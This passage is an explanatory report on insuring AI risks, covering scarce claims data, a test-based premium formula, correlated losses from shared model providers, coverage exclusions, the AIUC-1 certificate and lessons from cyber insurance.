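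Insurers have far less than ten years of records for most AI products. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 26 insurance products and exclusions using public documents up to May 2026. They found no published claims history for any of the products that explicitly covered AI. Two of the best-known sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been selling such cover for less than two years. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but does not publish figures for that business.

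Leung and colleagues also cite a companion study that compared insurance cover with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found that insurers had concentrated on different problems from the ones people reported. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. This does not prove that the insurers chose badly, because public incidents are a biased sample. A deepfake is more likely to make the news than a model that slowly gets worse.

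Even a good claims record would soon be out of date, because developers replace their models so often. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that insurers use tests in place of past claims. Attempts to break a system would suggest how bad an accident could be, tests under normal conditions would suggest how often one might happen, and data on usage would show how many chances there are for something to go wrong. Their formula is

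premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation)/(1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust it for the system's design and the industry that uses it, and "accumulation" adds a charge for the risk that many customers have losses at once. In the example, the expected loss for a developer with a good score is $1.8 million. With a 20% charge for accumulation, a 10% profit margin and no other adjustment, the premium becomes $1.8 million × 1.2/0.9 = $2.4 million. That is more than the $2 million a safe developer will pay, so the charge and margin could stop safe developers from buying insurance that they would buy at a premium equal to the expected loss.

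Tests can give reasonable estimates of the probability of common failures, such as a customer-service agent inventing a refund policy. They are much less useful for estimating the probability of the very rare failures that could bankrupt an insurer.

### When every customer has the same accident

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, meaning that an insurer learns nothing about one customer's risk from another's accident. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it does not need enormous reserves.

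If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $1 billion all at once. To be sure of paying, it would need to hold about 50 times as much money as in the first case.

Insurers could realistically face losses across many policyholders at once because, according to Trout and colleagues, three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. Leung and colleagues consider this the only really new problem that AI creates for insurers, and they found no product that covered such losses.

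Leung and colleagues compare six possible remedies, some of which need no insurer. A firm can arrange to switch to another developer's model in an emergency, and developers already promise to cover certain customer losses, such as some copyright claims. Companies in one industry could form a shared fund. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a good return unless a specified disaster happens, but nobody has agreed which AI event should trigger a payout. A government guarantee could cover the largest losses, although they think it politically unlikely before a disaster has occurred.

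### What insurers cover and exclude

Most insurance cover for AI is unintentional. Older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability may pay for a loss involving AI because they don't mention it. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and cite an estimate that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers that don't know they are covering AI can't reward customers for using it safely.

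Many insurers are now removing this cover. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms shared by American insurers have included optional clauses excluding generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for other types of policy. Leung and colleagues found that it ruled out cover for 39 of the 55 AI threats they examined.

Other insurers have begun to offer explicit cover. Leung and colleagues recorded what each of the 26 products publicly offered for each of the 55 threats. In the 461 cases where they could identify a position, the products claimed to cover the threat in 52.7%, were unclear in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. The coverage figure is probably too high because it relies partly on marketing material, and the contracts may cover less. Insurers were most willing to cover familiar losses, such as false answers, leaks of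 sensitive data and copyright claims.

Insurance cover for AI is small compared with the damage a frontier model might cause. AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million. A $50 million policy would pay 5% of the losses from a $1 billion disaster.

Most of these products are for firms that use AI or build products with it. Frontier developers also buy ordinary business insurance, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains when it might pay. A policy for technology errors could pay if an AI agent gave a client wrong information, and general liability insurance could pay if AI in a physical product injured somebody. But such policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The disasters that most worry people about frontier AI are therefore largely uninsured, and premiums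 give developers no reason to prevent them.

### What underwriters ask, and what AIUC-1 certifies

An underwriter is the person who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask questions such as these about an AI agent:

- Does it deal with customers or only with staff?
- Does it recommend actions or carry them out, and how closely do people supervise it?
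- Who is responsible for its risks, and can that person explain its main safeguards?
- What did tests find before its release, and what incidents have happened since?
- Can the company quickly return to an earlier version?

Some of these questions concern practices the underwriter cannot observe, and a questionnaire only records the company's own answers. An independent certificate could provide better evidence.

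To be certified under AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025, a company has to show that it has certain safeguards and that its AI agent reaches set scores in tests. The international standard ISO 42001 requires companies to test reliability but sets no scores they must reach. AIUC-1 also requires specific safeguards against false answers, such as filters that check whether an answer has support, while ISO 42001 does not mention false answers. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and the tests are also quarterly.

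AIUC-1 covers firms that deploy AI agents but sets no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. A bank's certified agent may run on a model from a developer with poor security. An insurer could not learn from the certificate whether that developer tests its models carefully, so the certificate cannot replace a safety score for the developer.

According to Leung and colleagues, AIUC ties its own insurance to an AIUC-1 audit. This is the clearest case of an insurer using such a certificate. The link can affect who gets cover without affecting what each customer pays. No insurer is publicly known to base a frontier developer's premium on a safety score or an AIUC-1 certificate. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base premiums on test scores, but they do not report that any insurer already does.

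Some of the people making these recommendations would profit from them. Trout and three of his co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work for AIUC, which sells both the insurance and the standard. Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the insurance brokers Aon and Tysers, and two work for Anthropic and OpenAI. That report discloses AIUC's interest and lists drawbacks of its standard. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied, so their account of the market deserves somewhat more weight.

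### The warning from cyber insurance

An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether insurers will spread good practice or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering". Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers mostly to shield policyholders, based on what happened with cyber insurance.

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would collect data on attacks, learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers based their premiums on a company's revenue and industry rather than on how well it protected itself. In the earlier example, an insurer that did this would charge two developers of the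 same size $3 million each, however safe they were.

Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons for this failure. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. The data insurers did have became obsolete when attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

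Insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it required a second proof of identity at login but have forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. A proper inspection might have found the gap, but brokers and customers disliked intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business to one that did not.

Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. They supplied lawyers to manage the response, and some of those lawyers did not want a written record of which safeguards had failed, because a victim might use it in court. The same fear of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason to keep their safety results private.

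Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder because there is less agreement about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to build good records. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require reporting, tests and audits instead of waiting for insurers to act.

Some evidence on cyber insurance is more favourable. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard practice. Trout and colleagues point out that some cyber insurers do much better than others. In 2019, the share of premiums spent on claims and related costs was 53 percentage points higher among the worst-performing quarter of large insurers than among the best. The gap grew to 74 points in 2020, during the ransomware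 surge. They also cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies, compared with about 250% across the economy.

These figures are compatible with insurers making their customers safer, but also with insurers choosing customers who were already safe. An insurer that turns away careless companies will pay fewer claims even if it prevents no attacks. Careful companies may also be more likely to buy insurance. The evidence that insurers can sometimes identify safer companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make companies safer.

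### When insurance could make developers safer

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. In 1894, American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was then a new fire hazard. Its mark became a common condition for insurance, and building codes later required certified products for some uses. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their findings. On a $5 million annual premium, that would be worth up to about $2 million a year to a safe operator.

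According to Trout's 2025 article, insurance creates moral hazard, so it can reduce harm overall only if insurers more than offset that effect by inspecting customers, varying premiums, refusing bad risks or paying for safety research. Insurance also has more room to help where companies were taking too little care before they were insured.

By this reasoning, Trout expects little benefit for small, frequent accidents that affect a developer's own customers, because developers already have a reason to prevent accidents that could make customers complain or leave. He expects much more benefit for rare disasters that harm outsiders, where competition pushes developers to hurry and overconfident founders may ignore the danger. Reputation also works worst for these risks, as Shapiro's premiums showed.

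But insurers are least willing to cover these disasters and least able to predict them. Trout concludes that governments would have to require the insurance. He proposes a narrow requirement limited to catastrophic risks, preferably met through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring only itself through a company it owned. A shared insurer would have no rival offering lighter inspections, and each developer would have a reason to object if another were careless.

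This answers Schwarcz and Wolff's objection that competition makes insurers lenient, but not their doubt about whether anyone knows which safeguards to require. An insurer with few customers would also have little claims data, and a monopoly might charge too much. Trout's job gives him an interest in the spread of AI insurance, although AIUC did not fund the article.

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of private insurance in total. The government would have to insure losses above that level, or victims would go unpaid.

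Liability insurance also depends on someone being legally responsible for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, argues that insurance alone will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. If courts do not hold a developer liable when a criminal misuses its model, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to ask about the developer's safeguards. Even an accurate score for resisting misuse could then have no effect on the developer's premium.

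Regulators could help insurers by collecting information that insurers cannot get themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff praise SB 53 partly because its reports could help build the records that cyber insurers lacked. But the law keeps individual incident reports confidential, so insurers cannot read them either. From 2027, California must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents. An insurer could use it to estimate how common serious incidents are across the industry, but not to decide which developer should pay $1.8 million and which $4.2 million.
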